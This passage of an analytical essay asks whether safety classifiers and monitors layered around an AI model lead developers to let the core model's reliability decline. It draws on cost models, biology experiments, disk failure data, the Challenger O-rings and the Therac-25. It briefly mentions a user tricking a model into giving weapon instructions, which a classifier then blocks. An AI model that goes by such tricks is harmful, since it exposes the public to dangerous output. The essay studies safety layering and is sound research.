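Here *m* is the miss rate, *h* is what the developer loses when a failure reaches the world, and *r* is what it loses when a layer catches one. *C*(*p*) is the cost of making the core model that reliable, including safety data, computing power, staff time and delay, divided by the number of requests the model will handle. The expression in square brackets is the average loss from a core failure, so it measures the pressure on the developer to prevent one. Without layers, *m* is 1 and the pressure is *h*.

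Start with *r* = 0, so that caught failures cost nothing, and suppose *C* = *k* ln(1/*p*). On this curve, every tenfold improvement in reliability costs the same amount, about 2.3*k*. The developer should keep improving the model until the cost of a further small reduction in *p* equals the harm it prevents. That happens when *k*/*p* = *mh*, which gives

*p* = *k*/(*mh*)

and a system failure rate of

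*p* × *m* = *k*/*h*

The miss rate has cancelled out. If the layers catch 99% of failures, the developer lets the core model become 100 times worse, and the public is exactly as safe as before. But the developer spends 4.6*k* less on reliability, so it would gain from installing any layers that cost less than that in total, even though they prevent no failures overall. In Lynch's model, the benefit of added layers is also fully offset, but the organisms save nothing. *Evolutionary layering and the limits to cellular perfection* (2012) concludes that they may even use extra energy for no lasting gain.

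The result changes if reliability gets more expensive as the model improves. Suppose *C* = *k*/*p*, so that halving the failure rate doubles the total cost. The core model's optimal failure rate is then *p* = √(*k*/(*mh*)). Adding a layer with *m* = 0.01 raises that rate by a factor of 10 instead of 100, and the system becomes 10 times safer.

Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, studied teams whose members each check a system for errors. When more people join, everyone makes less effort, because somebody else will probably find the error. Cheng found that, in general, an extra checker makes the system safer only if the marginal cost of reliability rises by more than 1% for every 1% fall in an individual's failure rate. The rise is 2% when reliability costs *k*/*p*, but exactly 1% when it costs *k* ln(1/*p*), in which case the extra checker doesn't make the system any safer. If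 the rise were only 0.5%, adding a layer with *m* = 0.01 would make the core model's failure rate 10,000 times higher and the system's 100 times higher.

The shape of the cost curve is therefore crucial, and there is some reason to expect a steep one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) assumes that the accident rate falls as a power of the amount of safety training data, in line with the scaling laws found for neural networks, and that cost is proportional to the data. If ten times the data cuts accidents to a tenth, the cost curve is *k*/*p*. If the same cut takes a hundred times the data, the curve is *k*/*p*², and the layer in the example makes the core model only 4.6 times worse and the system about 22 times safer. But Tsoy analyses only lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks, which may not follow such a regular relationship.

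### What a caught failure costs

So far the model treats a caught failure as harmless, but the customer still gets a refusal, an unfinished job or a weaker model's answer. Customers who run into this often may switch to a competitor, and the developer may also have to pay staff to review flagged conversations. *r* includes all of these losses. It excludes losses from false alarms, where a layer blocks a request that the core model would have handled properly, because making the core model more reliable would not prevent them.

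Suppose a caught failure costs a twentieth as much as a missed one, so *r* = 0.05*h*. With *m* = 0.01, the pressure is

0.01*h* + 0.99 × 0.05*h* = 0.0595*h*

The layer reduces the pressure on the core model about 17-fold, compared with 100-fold when *r* = 0. Caught failures account for 83% of the remaining pressure. Even a perfect layer could reduce the pressure only 20-fold, because the developer would still pay *r* for every failure.

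The table shows the best choice for a developer whose core model would fail once in 1,000 requests if it had no layers.

| Cost of reliability | Cost of a caught failure | Core failure rate behind the layer | System failure rate | Gain in safety from the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* ln(1/*p*) | 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | none |
| *k* ln(1/*p*) | 0.05*h* | 1 in 60 | 1 in 6,000 | 6-fold |
| *k*/*p* | 0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10-fold |
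| *k*/*p* | 0.05*h* | 1 in 244 | 1 in 24,400 | 24-fold |
| Core model stays the same | any | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100-fold |

The core model gets worse in every row except the last, but the system never becomes less safe. On these assumptions, the layer's main disadvantage is that the developer gets only part of the 100-fold gain predicted by simple multiplication.

However, the pressure from *r* is strongest for failures that interrupt ordinary customers, such as an agent deleting the wrong file or an assistant using offensive language. When a classifier blocks someone who has tricked the model into giving instructions for a weapon, the developer loses almost nothing, since it doesn't want that person's business. For such requests, *r* is close to zero while *h* may be enormous. The layers therefore relax the pressure most, in relative terms, for some of the most dangerous failures.

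A rule can override this calculation. If the developer refuses to release a model whose core failure rate exceeds a fixed limit, and that limit is lower than the cheapest rate, the layers have no effect on *p*. OpenAI's safety bar for the core model could work this way if it stays fixed.

### When several teams share the work

The cost model assumes a single decision-maker who pays for everything, but in practice one team may train the model while another builds the classifiers. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian studied systems whose reliability depends on the efforts of several people, each of whom pays for their own effort and bears only part of the harm from a failure.

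He considered three cases, in which reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the greatest effort or on the smallest. When it depends on the greatest effort, only the person with the most to gain per unit of cost does any work, and everyone else free-rides. The same happens when it depends on the sum. Each person has a level of reliability beyond which further effort isn't worthwhile to them, and once the person with the highest level has taken reliability past everyone else's, the others have no reason to contribute.

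A layered AI system often resembles the case in which efforts add up. Its failure rate is *p* × *m*, so a tenfold improvement in either the core model or the classifiers has the same effect. If every tenfold improvement costs a team the same amount, as with *k* ln(1/*p*), Varian's result applies exactly. The greatest effort decides the outcome when the layers overlap completely, for example if the classifiers catch everything that the model's own refusals would have stopped. The smallest effort decides it when attackers can choose the least protected of several ways into a system. No team can then free-ride on the others' efforts or gain by doing more than the least careful team.

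Suppose the same improvement in reliability costs the core team 1 and the classifier team 2, and a system failure does 500 of harm to the core team and 4,000 to the classifier team. Acting alone, the core team would accept a failure rate of 1 in 500, and the classifier team would accept 1 in 2,000. The classifier team then does all the work, at twice the cost, and the rate settles at 1 in 2,000. The best result for the two teams together would be for the core team to do all the work and reach 1 in 4,500.

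The order of work can make this worse. A developer usually trains the core model before it finishes the classifiers, so the core team may be able to leave problems for the classifier team to fix. Varian shows that reliability is never higher when people act in turn than when they act at the same time, and is sometimes lower. Suppose the core team cares more about reliability and would reach a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 by itself, while the classifier team would stop at 1 in 500. If both teams need the same effort to reach a given failure rate, the core team still does better by doing nothing and letting the classifier team reach 1 in 500, because the extra failures hurt it less than the work would have. This tactic works only if the classifier team can't credibly refuse to step in.

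A single manager who controls both budgets and is responsible for all the harm has no reason to free-ride, but may still make the core model less reliable than it would be without classifiers. Suppose both the core model and the classifiers follow the steeper cost curve, at the same price, and that the core model alone would fail once in 1,000 requests. The manager's cheapest plan is a core model that fails once in 100 requests and classifiers that miss 1 failure in 100. The system then fails once in 10,000 requests, and the total cost, including the harm from failures, falls by 85%. Choosing the weaker core model is good management here, as long as the estimates of *p* and *m* are right.

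No single manager can solve the problem when different companies do the work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose AI and another that adapts it for a particular use. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. If a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the second company only, the first can do less on safety because the second must make up the difference.

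The final product can even end up less safe than without the rule. Suppose the companies split the revenue equally, each unit of safety brings in 2 units of revenue, and a company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without the rule, each adds 0.5, so the product's safety is 1. If the second company must bring the product to at least 0.8, the first earns most by adding nothing. The second then adds just enough to comply, and the product's safety is only 0.8. Laufer and colleagues find that a suitable minimum for both companies can prevent this.

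Tsoy finds no such backfiring in an economic model with several competing firms, a different cost curve and explicit bargaining over the price of access. In that model, a minimum safety level for either the provider or its customers increases investment in safety. The provider may still invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of the safety it creates for the firms that use its AI model. Both papers are about companies that improve the same AI model in turn, so they apply only indirectly to external filters. In both, though, the company at the start of the chain may have too little reason to make its model safe.

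Even a single company with one budget may ignore some of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread over many people, appear late or are hard to trace to their source. In the cost model, this makes the developer's *h* smaller than the true harm. If the developer bears only a tenth of the harm, the system failure rate is about three times too high with the steeper cost curve and ten times too high with *k* ln(1/*p*). With *k* ln(1/*p*), if caught failures cost nothing, better classifiers would not reduce the system failure rate at all, because the developer would spend less on the core model in response.

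## What experiments on organisms show

A protective layer causes decay only if it hides defects from selection, the hidden defects become more common, and they do harm once the layer is gone. Biologists have tested each of these steps, though rarely all of them in one organism. Frank looked to the history of life and found it "challenging to find compelling examples in biology", but experimenters can add or remove a protection themselves.

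### Beetles raised without their parents

Burying beetles breed on the body of a small dead animal, such as a mouse. The parents strip off the fur, roll the flesh into a ball, coat it with antimicrobial fluid and bury it. Once the larvae hatch, the parents feed them and fight off microbes and rival insects. In the laboratory, *Nicrophorus vespilloides* larvae can survive without care after hatching, so experimenters can remove the parents' care and observe the effects.

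Pascoal and colleagues interbred wild beetles from four woodlands and divided the offspring into four populations. For 20 generations, parents in the two Full Care populations stayed with their young, while the researchers removed parents in the two No Care populations about 53 hours after pairing, when the nest was ready but the eggs had not yet hatched. All four populations then had one generation of full care, to reduce any effects of the parents' own upbringing.

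The researchers then mated brothers with sisters for up to eight generations, which exposes harmful gene variants that a working second copy would otherwise mask. They started with about 45 pairs per treatment and kept other lineages outbred as controls. Only half the lineages of each kind received parental care. The design had eight treatments, one for each combination of population history, breeding (inbred or outbred) and current care (present or absent).

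Every inbred lineage died out, while the outbred ones were still breeding when the experiment ended. When parents provided no care, inbred lineages from the Full Care populations died out faster than those from the No Care populations, reaching 50% extinction one generation sooner. This difference disappeared when parents provided care.

The effect was moderate. The survival model's coefficients imply that losing care shortened an inbred lineage's survival by about 58% if its ancestors had evolved with care, and by about 47% if they had not. Most of the harm from removing the layer therefore occurred whether or not the lineage had evolved with it, and a history of protection added a smaller amount.

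Pascoal and colleagues infer that the Full Care populations carried a greater mutation load, but the No Care populations had also adapted to life without parents. According to *Gene body methylation evolves during the sustained loss of parental care*, No Care broods succeeded as often as Full Care broods by generation 13, and their larvae evolved relatively larger jaws, hatched closer together and cooperated more. Such adaptations could help a lineage survive without care even if it carried as many harmful mutations as a Full Care lineage.

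Adaptations of this kind should help outbred broods too, so the outbred controls provide a check. In the first generation, the researchers detected no effect of history on outbred broods, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. The extra benefit of a No Care history when care was absent was 0.64 on the model's scale for inbred broods (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 1.3) and 0.25 for outbred broods (−0.46 to 0.97), so it could have been equally large in both. With only two populations per regime, chance differences between populations are also hard to exclude.

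Even if the load explanation is right, the protected beetles had probably not got worse. Wild beetles usually care for their young, so the founders would have carried any defects that care had allowed to persist. Pascoal and colleagues presume that selection then removed some of these from the No Care populations, because 20 generations is a short time for new mutations to build up. On this reading, the experiment is an example of forgone improvement, in which the protected populations kept defects that the unprotected ones lost.

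### Genomes and heat

Mashoodh, Trowsdale and colleagues (2023), in *Parental care shapes the evolution of molecular genetic variation*, later looked for the difference in the beetles' DNA by sequencing pooled samples from the same four populations after 30 generations. Genetic diversity based on the number of variable sites was about 2% higher with parental care in both pairs of populations. Diversity based on the average difference between two individuals was higher with care in only one pair.

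Both Full Care populations also had more variation that changes proteins, relative to silent variation, and such changes are more likely to be harmful. Population size doesn't explain this, because the No Care populations were slightly larger on average, which should have preserved more of their diversity. But rapid adaptation also reduces variation, and the sequences don't show which variants do harm. Mashoodh and colleagues think the No Care populations quickly lost variation that the wild founders had already accumulated, which fits the idea that the protected beetles changed little.

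In *Can recent evolutionary history promote resilience to environmental change?*, Bladon, Pascoal and Kilner (2024) tested the same populations after 45 generations to see whether a history of care had made them more vulnerable to a different kind of stress, heat. They kept 1,281 young adults at 22, 25 or 28 °C for two weeks while the beetles matured, then bred the survivors. Survival was 94% among the Full Care beetles and 87% among the No Care beetles, and the gap was similar at every temperature. If hidden mutations had made the Full Care populations generally fragile, their survival should have been lower. The populations' history made no detectable difference to egg laying, hatching or the other traits the researchers measured.

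This result conflicts with the earlier one, and Bladon and colleagues reject the mutation-load explanation for it. They suspect that chance genetic differences between the founding groups mattered more. But the two experiments tested different things. The heat test began after the larval stage, when parental care matters most, and the researchers did not deliberately inbreed the beetles, so harmful recessive variants could have stayed hidden. The survival figures count against the claim that protected populations become fragile in general. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when a population loses the particular protection it evolved with.

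### Chaperones and damaged proteins

Chaperones protect at a much smaller scale. A protein is a long chain that works only when it folds into the right shape. If it misfolds, water-repelling stretches that belong inside end up on the surface, where they make proteins clump together. Chaperones bind to these stretches and help the chain refold. In *E. coli*, DnaK holds and releases short stretches of the chain, while GroEL encloses the whole protein in a cage where it can fold undisturbed. A mutation can destabilise a protein much as heat does, so chaperones might also rescue proteins with inherited defects.

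*RNA chaperones buffer deleterious mutations in E. coli* (Rudan, Schneider and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to test this. The experimenter gives extra chaperone to a strain that has accumulated harmful mutations and to its healthy ancestor. If the chaperone hides the damage, the mutated strain should gain more. *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* (Tawfeeq, Voordeckers and colleagues, 2024) reports that extra GroEL improved the fitness of heavily mutated bacteria but not of their ancestors. *Molecular chaperones and selection against mutations* (Tomala and Korona, 2008) describes better growth with extra GroEL or extra DnaK. In other experiments, bacteria that survived a build-up of mutations had raised levels of both chaperones, so the protective layer seems to have grown as the parts it protects got worse.

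Strains with many mutations are hard to interpret, however. Tomala and Korona point out that some of the mutations must have reduced the amount of a protein rather than its stability, and extra chaperones could help for that reason instead. In experiments on single mutations, which give cleaner evidence, extra GroEL suppressed the effects of heat-sensitive mutations, which typically make proteins unstable, but not those of cold-sensitive mutations.

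Rudan and colleagues found the same kind of masking with RNA chaperones, which help RNA molecules fold. Extra chaperones raised the fitness of a weakened strain that had evolved in the laboratory for about 40,000 generations, but had little effect on its ancestor. The benefit disappeared when the researchers disabled the chaperones' active part. A second weakened strain had only 12 single-letter mutations. They put seven of these into the ancestor one at a time and found one that both reduced fitness and did less harm with extra chaperone.

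These results are direct evidence of masking, but they don't show that chaperones cause mutations to accumulate, because the cells got the extra chaperone after the damage. In other experiments, the cells had the extra chaperone first. Tawfeeq and colleagues describe one in which researchers repeatedly introduced mutations into particular *E. coli* genes, and more of the mutations persisted in cells with extra GroEL.

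Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chaperonin recognition of protein dynamics drives drug resistance*, exposed *E. coli* to rising doses of an antibiotic for 200 to 300 generations. Lineages with extra GroEL and its partner GroES accumulated more mutations in and around the gene for the enzyme that the antibiotic blocks. One variant from these lineages tolerated 2.5 times the usual dose, but lost this advantage completely when the researchers reduced the amount of chaperone. The enzyme still folded normally, so this was not the predicted decay and exposure, although it resembles it. GroEL helped by unfolding and refolding the enzyme, which dislodged the antibiotic. A cell can therefore come to depend on a layer for a new ability without any decay in the part that the layer acts on.

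### Chaperones that expose defects

Hsp90, a chaperone found in animals, plants and yeast, is the best-known protein that seems to mask genetic defects. When researchers impair it in fruit flies, one strain develops deformed eyes and another deformed wings, as though each had been carrying its own hidden variants.

An experiment on yeast, described by Tawfeeq and colleagues, compared wild strains with laboratory strains that had accumulated new mutations under little or no selection. Blocking Hsp90 increased the variation among the wild strains but reduced it among the laboratory strains. Hsp90 therefore does not generally hide new mutations, and often makes their effects more visible. It appears to hide so many in wild yeast because selection has already removed the mutations it does not hide. The persistence of hidden variants fits the theory of relaxed selection, but judging Hsp90 by the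 variants that survive in nature overstates how much it protects against new damage.

A chaperone can also make a defect more harmful. Tomala and Korona cite growing evidence that some chaperones send unstable proteins to be destroyed, including some that might still have worked. The cell then loses the protein, and selection against the mutation gets stronger. In the developer's cost model, this corresponds to a layer that catches a failure at a high cost, *r*, and so keeps up the pressure on the core model. Tomala and Korona also report that, in yeast lacking the chaperones that act on proteins as the cell makes them, a range of destabilising mutations did no more harm than in normal yeast. Under the masking theory, they should have done more.

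### How fast protected proteins evolve

If chaperones relax selection, the proteins that rely on them, called clients, should evolve faster. Biologists usually measure this by comparing mutations that alter a protein with silent mutations, which do not. Tawfeeq and colleagues cite a study in which clients of the chaperone GroEL had a higher ratio of altering to silent mutations than proteins that fold without it.

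Other differences between proteins can produce such a result. For example, proteins that cells make in large amounts evolve slowly whether or not a chaperone helps them. In *Interplay between Chaperones and Protein Disorder Promotes the Evolution of Protein Networks*, Pechmann and Frydman (2014) controlled for this abundance and for how much of each protein has no fixed structure. They also separated the changes most likely to destabilise a protein from milder ones. The table compares clients with non-clients.

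| Clients | Overall rate of change | Destabilising changes relative to milder ones |
|---|---|---|
| GroEL, *E. coli* | No clear difference | More |
| Hsp90, human, strongly dependent | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Hsp90, human, weakly dependent | No clear difference | More |
| SSB, yeast, strongly dependent | Slower | Fewer |
| SSB, yeast, weakly dependent | No clear difference | More |

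GroEL's clients did not evolve faster overall, but they had accumulated a larger share of risky changes. In contrast, the strongest clients of SSB, a yeast chaperone that binds proteins as they are made, evolved more slowly and accumulated fewer risky changes than proteins that SSB does not help.

Pechmann and Frydman suggest that strongly dependent proteins are so hard to fold that they already use all the help a chaperone can give. Any further damage then reduces fitness, so selection stays strict. Weakly dependent proteins don't use all the available help, so the chaperone can offset some further damage. If this is right, a layer's spare capacity relaxes selection, and a part can rely heavily on a layer while selection on that part remains strong. But these are comparisons between existing proteins, and nobody knows how the same proteins would have evolved without the chaperone.

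### Simulated embryos that repair themselves

A computer simulation allows that comparison because the programmer can run evolution with and without the layer. In *Cellular Competency during Development Alters Evolutionary Dynamics in an Artificial Embryogeny Model*, Lakshwin Shreesha and Michael Levin represented each embryo as a row of 50 numbers, one per cell. An embryo's fitness depended on how close its numbers were to ascending order, with 100% for perfect order and 50% for a random arrangement. In some populations, neighbouring cells could swap places to improve the order before selection. The fittest tenth of each generation reproduced, but their offspring inherited the order from before any swaps.

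Populations without repair took more than 200 generations to reach perfect fitness. Populations allowed up to 400 repair swaps per embryo reached it in fewer than six. But their inherited order improved for only a few generations and then stopped, because repair could correct the remaining disorder.

In another version, the number of swaps could also evolve. Within about 20 generations, the quality of an embryo's inherited order no longer correlated with its fitness. The inherited order of the fittest embryo reached 57% and then fell to 52%, barely better than random, while the repaired embryo remained perfect. The inherited order in the simulation therefore missed a good deal of possible improvement but got only slightly worse.

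Repair carried no fitness penalty in these runs. When Shreesha and Levin added a small penalty proportional to an embryo's repair ability, the inherited order kept improving and the populations gradually relied less on repair. The relaxation of selection thus depended on the absence of a penalty, and nobody has measured how much such repair reduces a living embryo's fitness. Shreesha and Levin call their system a toy model. It shows that the logic works under the rules they chose, which is weaker evidence than a decline in a real organism.

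### What nobody has yet observed

Masking is the best-supported step. Extra chaperones reduce the harm done by identified mutations. Schrader, Hughes and colleagues (2022) note in *Can age‐related changes in parental care modulate inbreeding depression?* that parental care reduces the harm of inbreeding in several species whose young can survive without care. The beetle experiment showed directly that removing care exposes a difference between populations with different histories. The genome data support the inference that this difference consists of harmful mutations, but do not prove it.

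Evidence that organisms become more dependent on a layer over time is mostly indirect. *From facultative to obligatory parental care* describes wide variation among species of burying beetle in how much the larvae rely on their parents. Growing dependence could have produced this variation, but comparing living species doesn't show what caused it.

None of these experiments shows a population gaining a new kind of protection and the parts it protects then becoming worse than they were before. The closest case is the duplicate genes that mutations inactivated in *E. coli*, but there the protection was a complete second copy of the same part. Parental care and chaperones are more like the filters and monitors around a language model, because they are separate mechanisms that compensate for defects in many different parts.

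Frank wrote in 2007 that the logic of his theory "holds without doubt" but that its importance in the history of life was an open question. He proposed studying it in evolving microbes, using traits that are a burden to maintain, such as the ability to repair damage, and mechanisms that make those traits matter less. None of the experiments on beetles or chaperones measured how much a more reliable part burdens the organism, so they did not test what Frank considers the main route to decay, selection for less burdensome parts.

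## What happened to protected parts in engineered systems

Engineers keep design documents, test reports and repair logs, which sometimes show when a protection was added and what later happened to the parts behind it. Jens Rasmussen studied industrial safety for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. Drawing on such records, he argued in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that when a system relies on defence in depth and the pressure to save money dominates, its defences are likely to degenerate over time.

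In Rasmussen's explanation, instructions never settle every detail of a job, so people keep trying small variations, which he compares to the random movement of molecules in a gas. Workers discover which variations take less effort and managers encourage the ones that cost less, so working practice drifts towards the edge of what is safe. If a single defence stands between a mistake and an accident, people soon learn where the edge is. With several redundant defences, violating one has no immediate, visible effect, so people get no warning to stop.

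Suppose a ferry has three independent safeguards, each of which fails on 1 voyage in 100. All three fail together on one voyage in a million. If the crew stops using one of them to save a few minutes per voyage, the risk rises to 1 in 10,000. On a route with 1,000 voyages a year, that means an accident about once in ten years on average. If another department then drops a second safeguard, for reasons that look just as sensible, the average rises to about one accident every five weeks.

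Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. His diagram of the causes includes extra equipment on board, overloaded trucks, too many passengers, berth design, time pressure and a changed docking procedure. Different people were responsible for each, and none of them could see the state of the other defences, although the safety of their own decisions depended on it. Once a system reaches this condition, a normal variation in somebody's behaviour can set off the accident. Rasmussen adds that preventing that one action would probably only have postponed the disaster.

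In Rasmussen's account, as in Lynch's model, every defence is both a protective layer and a part that other layers protect. But Rasmussen's drift doesn't need mutations, because people vary how they work and savings determine the direction of the drift. This is closer to Frank's economic route to decay.

Rasmussen supports the claim mainly with accident reports, including those on Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl. This makes it hard to judge how common the drift is, since anyone who starts from an accident will find defences that failed. A fair estimate would need records from similar plants that had no accidents. He doesn't claim that the drift is inevitable. Safety campaigns can counter it, though in his view only while they last, and he expects more from making the limits of safe operation visible to the people working near them.

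Marais and Leveson, in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, argue that engineers may also try less hard to find design errors when they expect redundancy to limit the effects. They describe a US Air Force system with a relief valve to prevent excess pressure and a second valve for the operator to open if the first one failed. When the operator sent the command to open the first valve, it stayed shut, but the indicator lights came on because they showed only that power had reached the valve. The operator saw no reason to open the second one, and an explosion followed. According to Marais and Leveson, the engineers had thought they did not need to examine the wiring because there was a backup.

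### Cheap disks in redundant arrays

Frank's best example of component decay is the RAID array, short for redundant array of inexpensive disks. A small computer called a controller splits data into pieces and spreads them over several disks, with enough duplication to rebuild the contents of a failed disk. Staff can replace that disk without turning the system off. Frank argues that designers then chose cheaper disks that failed more often, but he gives no failure rates.

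Schroeder and Gibson, in *Disk failures in the real world*, collected replacement records for about 100,000 disks at supercomputing centres and internet companies, mostly from 2001 to 2006. Some were SCSI or Fibre Channel disks, which the industry presented as its most reliable. Others were SATA disks, common in desktop computers and often described as lower quality. The table shows the six largest groups. The specified failure rates are calculated from the average lifetimes on the manufacturers' datasheets.

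| Where the disks were | Type | Number of disks | Specified failures per year | Actual replacements per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet company | SCSI | 39,039 | 0.73% | 3.1% |
| Internet company, other sites | SCSI | 26,734 | 0.88% | 2.8% |
| Supercomputing centre | SATA | 11,000 | 0.88% | 3.3% |
| Various computing clusters | SATA | 8,430 | 0.88% | 2.2% |
| Various computing clusters, newer disks | SATA | 3,158 | 0.88% | 0.8% |
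| Same supercomputing centre | SCSI | 3,064 | 0.58% | 3.7% |

The fairest comparison is at the supercomputing centre, where both types of disk ran in the same system. According to the datasheets, the SCSI disks should have failed about a third less often than the SATA disks, but staff replaced the SCSI disks slightly more often. Schroeder and Gibson suspect that operating conditions matter more than the type of disk.

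There are reasons for caution about these replacement rates. The SATA disks with the lowest rate were less than a year old. The supercomputing centre also eventually rejected all 11,000 of its SATA disks because a failing lubricant caused errors, and the 3.3% figure excludes this mass replacement. Replaced disks have not always failed, either. One manufacturer reported no fault in 43% of the disks customers returned.

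*Empirical Measurements of Disk Failure Rates and Error Rates* (Gray and van Ingen, 2005) reports conflicting results from smaller samples. In one company's systems, 7.2% of SATA disks failed per year, compared with 2.8% of SCSI disks, but the SATA figure is based on only ten failures. The pattern was reversed at two large websites, where the annual failure rates were 3.3% for PATA, another cheap type of disk, and 6.0% for SCSI.

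These figures all compare cheap and expensive disks in use at about the same time, so they cannot show absolute decay, meaning that disks in general became less reliable after arrays spread. But Frank's example depends on cheap disks having relatively high failure rates, and the largest of these datasets contains little evidence that they do.

The lack of a difference is more surprising given how much unreliability an array can absorb. Suppose two disks hold the same data, and replacing a failed disk and copying the data back takes ten hours. If each disk fails independently at a rate of *f* per year, the pair loses data at a yearly rate of

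2*f* × *f* × 10/8,760

The formula uses 2*f* because either disk can fail first. The other must then fail during the next ten of the year's 8,760 hours. By this formula, each disk could fail about twice a year before the pair became as risky as a single disk with a failure rate of 0.88%.

Manufacturers had good reasons not to use all of that room. Every failed disk requires a technician and a new disk, so a caught failure still has a cost (*r* in the developer's budget model). At one of the supercomputing centres, about 90% of the problems that staff traced to disks ended in a replacement. Many buyers of cheap disks also have no array, so a manufacturer that sells the same disk to them and to data centres still has customers who lose their files when it fails. The same could apply to a language model that a company sells both with and without its safety layers.

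A designer can also use the formula to plan how far to relax disk reliability. If one data loss per million pairs per year is acceptable, the disks can fail at 2.1% a year. A cheap disk with a specified rate of 0.88% is well within that limit. But at 3%, the average that Schroeder and Gibson found, the pair would lose data about twice as often as the designer intended. Disks in one system also tend to fail close together, because they share heat, age and sometimes a manufacturing fault. In one large cluster, two disks failed within the same ten hours about twice as often as the usual model of independent failures predicts. If this also held within pairs, the true loss rate would be about four times the target.

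The designer's reasoning is sound, and the mistake would come from trusting the datasheet. Someone who keeps count of replacements can correct it.

Datasheets can be too pessimistic as well. They list a higher rate of uncorrectable read errors for cheap disks, one in every 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ bits, than for SCSI disks, one in every 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶. Gray and van Ingen tested this by reading 1.4 petabytes from cheap disks. At one error per 10¹⁴ bits, they should have seen 112 errors. The system recorded about 30, clustered in a few incidents, and they lost three files. In two other incidents, the operating system retried successfully, so the test program detected no problem. The error count therefore depended on whether errors were counted before or after this protective layer had handled them.

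### The second O-ring on the space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint in the right booster rocket, where the seals meant to hold back hot gas failed.

Each joint had two rubber O-rings, a primary seal and a backup. Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters for NASA, had based the design on the Titan III, a military rocket with one O-ring per joint and an excellent record. Tightly fitting insulation helped keep gas away from the Titan's ring, but the shuttle's O-rings took the main force of the pressure, with only putty in front of them. Thiokol also lengthened the metal tongue of the joint to make room for the second ring, which made it bend more easily. A test in 1977 showed that the joint opened under pressure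 when it should have tightened, and that the backup ring could lose contact with the metal at about 40% of the maximum pressure. The longer tongue needed for the backup ring had contributed to this movement.

In 1980, NASA nevertheless listed the joint as redundant. It withdrew that rating in December 1982, recognising that a leak past the primary ring alone could destroy the shuttle, but then waived its own redundancy requirement so that flights could continue. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that managers at both organisations continued to treat the backup as dependable. Several believed that it would fail only if the dimensions of the parts combined in the worst possible way.

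Meanwhile, hot gas was burning the primary rings, which nobody had expected when Thiokol designed the joint. Inspectors first found damage, 0.053 inches deep, after a flight in November 1981. When more appeared in February 1984, NASA approved the next flight, reasoning that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most and that a ring had held in a test with 0.095 inches missing. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, inspectors found that gas had passed a primary ring and heated the backup. Reviewers accepted the risk the following month because of "limited exposure and redundancy", although NASA had stopped rating the joint as redundant more than two years earlier.

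After a flight that April, Thiokol found that the primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed. The backup ring had held, but gas had eroded it too. NASA's booster manager placed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for every flight up to and including Challenger's.

The backup was only one reason for accepting the damage. The 1984 decision relied on the safety margin of the primary ring alone, and managers repeatedly pointed to earlier flights that had survived. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the commission's report, describes certification standards that gradually became less strict, including those for the shuttle's main engines. Civil aviation practice counted a crack in a turbine blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a complete fracture, relying on inspections to find cracks in time. Past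 success can therefore weaken a standard even when a part has no backup.

The standard that the booster joint had to meet deteriorated more than anything else in the booster. An AI developer's safety standard for the core model could deteriorate in the same way. Feynman objected to the claim that a ring eroded through a third of its radius had "a safety factor of three". The rings were not supposed to erode, so any erosion showed that the design had failed. He also reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

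The joint itself may also have got worse because of how technicians tested the two rings. They pumped air into the space between them, which could blow holes in the putty. During launch, hot gas then came through these holes in jets that burned the primary ring. As NASA raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage or leakage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. NASA and Thiokol knew about the connection but accepted it because the higher pressure tested the seal more reliably.

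Cold weakened both O-rings together. In Thiokol's tests, an O-ring at 100°F stayed in contact with metal surfaces as they moved apart. At 75°F, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F, it had still not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. The joint temperature at Challenger's launch was 31°F. Success on warm days was weak evidence of the miss rate that mattered, which was the backup ring's chance of failing in that cold, in a joint that was already opening, after the primary ring had failed to seal.

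### The Therac-25 and its missing interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six people, some of whom died. The standard account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The Therac-25's manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had developed an earlier model, the Therac-20, with a French company. The Therac-20 added a computer to equipment that could run without one, and kept that equipment's hardware interlocks, which prevent the beam from turning on when the settings are unsafe. For the Therac-25, AECL reused some of the older software but relied on software for more of the safety functions, and decided not to duplicate all the hardware interlocks.

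One programming error could make the software miss a correction if the operator finished it within the eight seconds or so that the machine needed to set its magnets. When an operator changed an entry from X-rays to electrons that quickly, part of the machine could follow the new entry while the rest followed the old one. Experienced operators were most likely to trigger the error because they typed quickly. Two patients at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, received overdoses this way in March and April 1986, and both died.

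Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago that used a Therac-20 for teaching, heard about the accidents. He had noticed that whenever a new class started on the machine, it blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, sometimes three times a week, and then the problem disappeared for months. The students made many different mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that certain sequences of corrections blew the fuses because of the same programming error. Independent circuits on the Therac-20 had stopped the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance.

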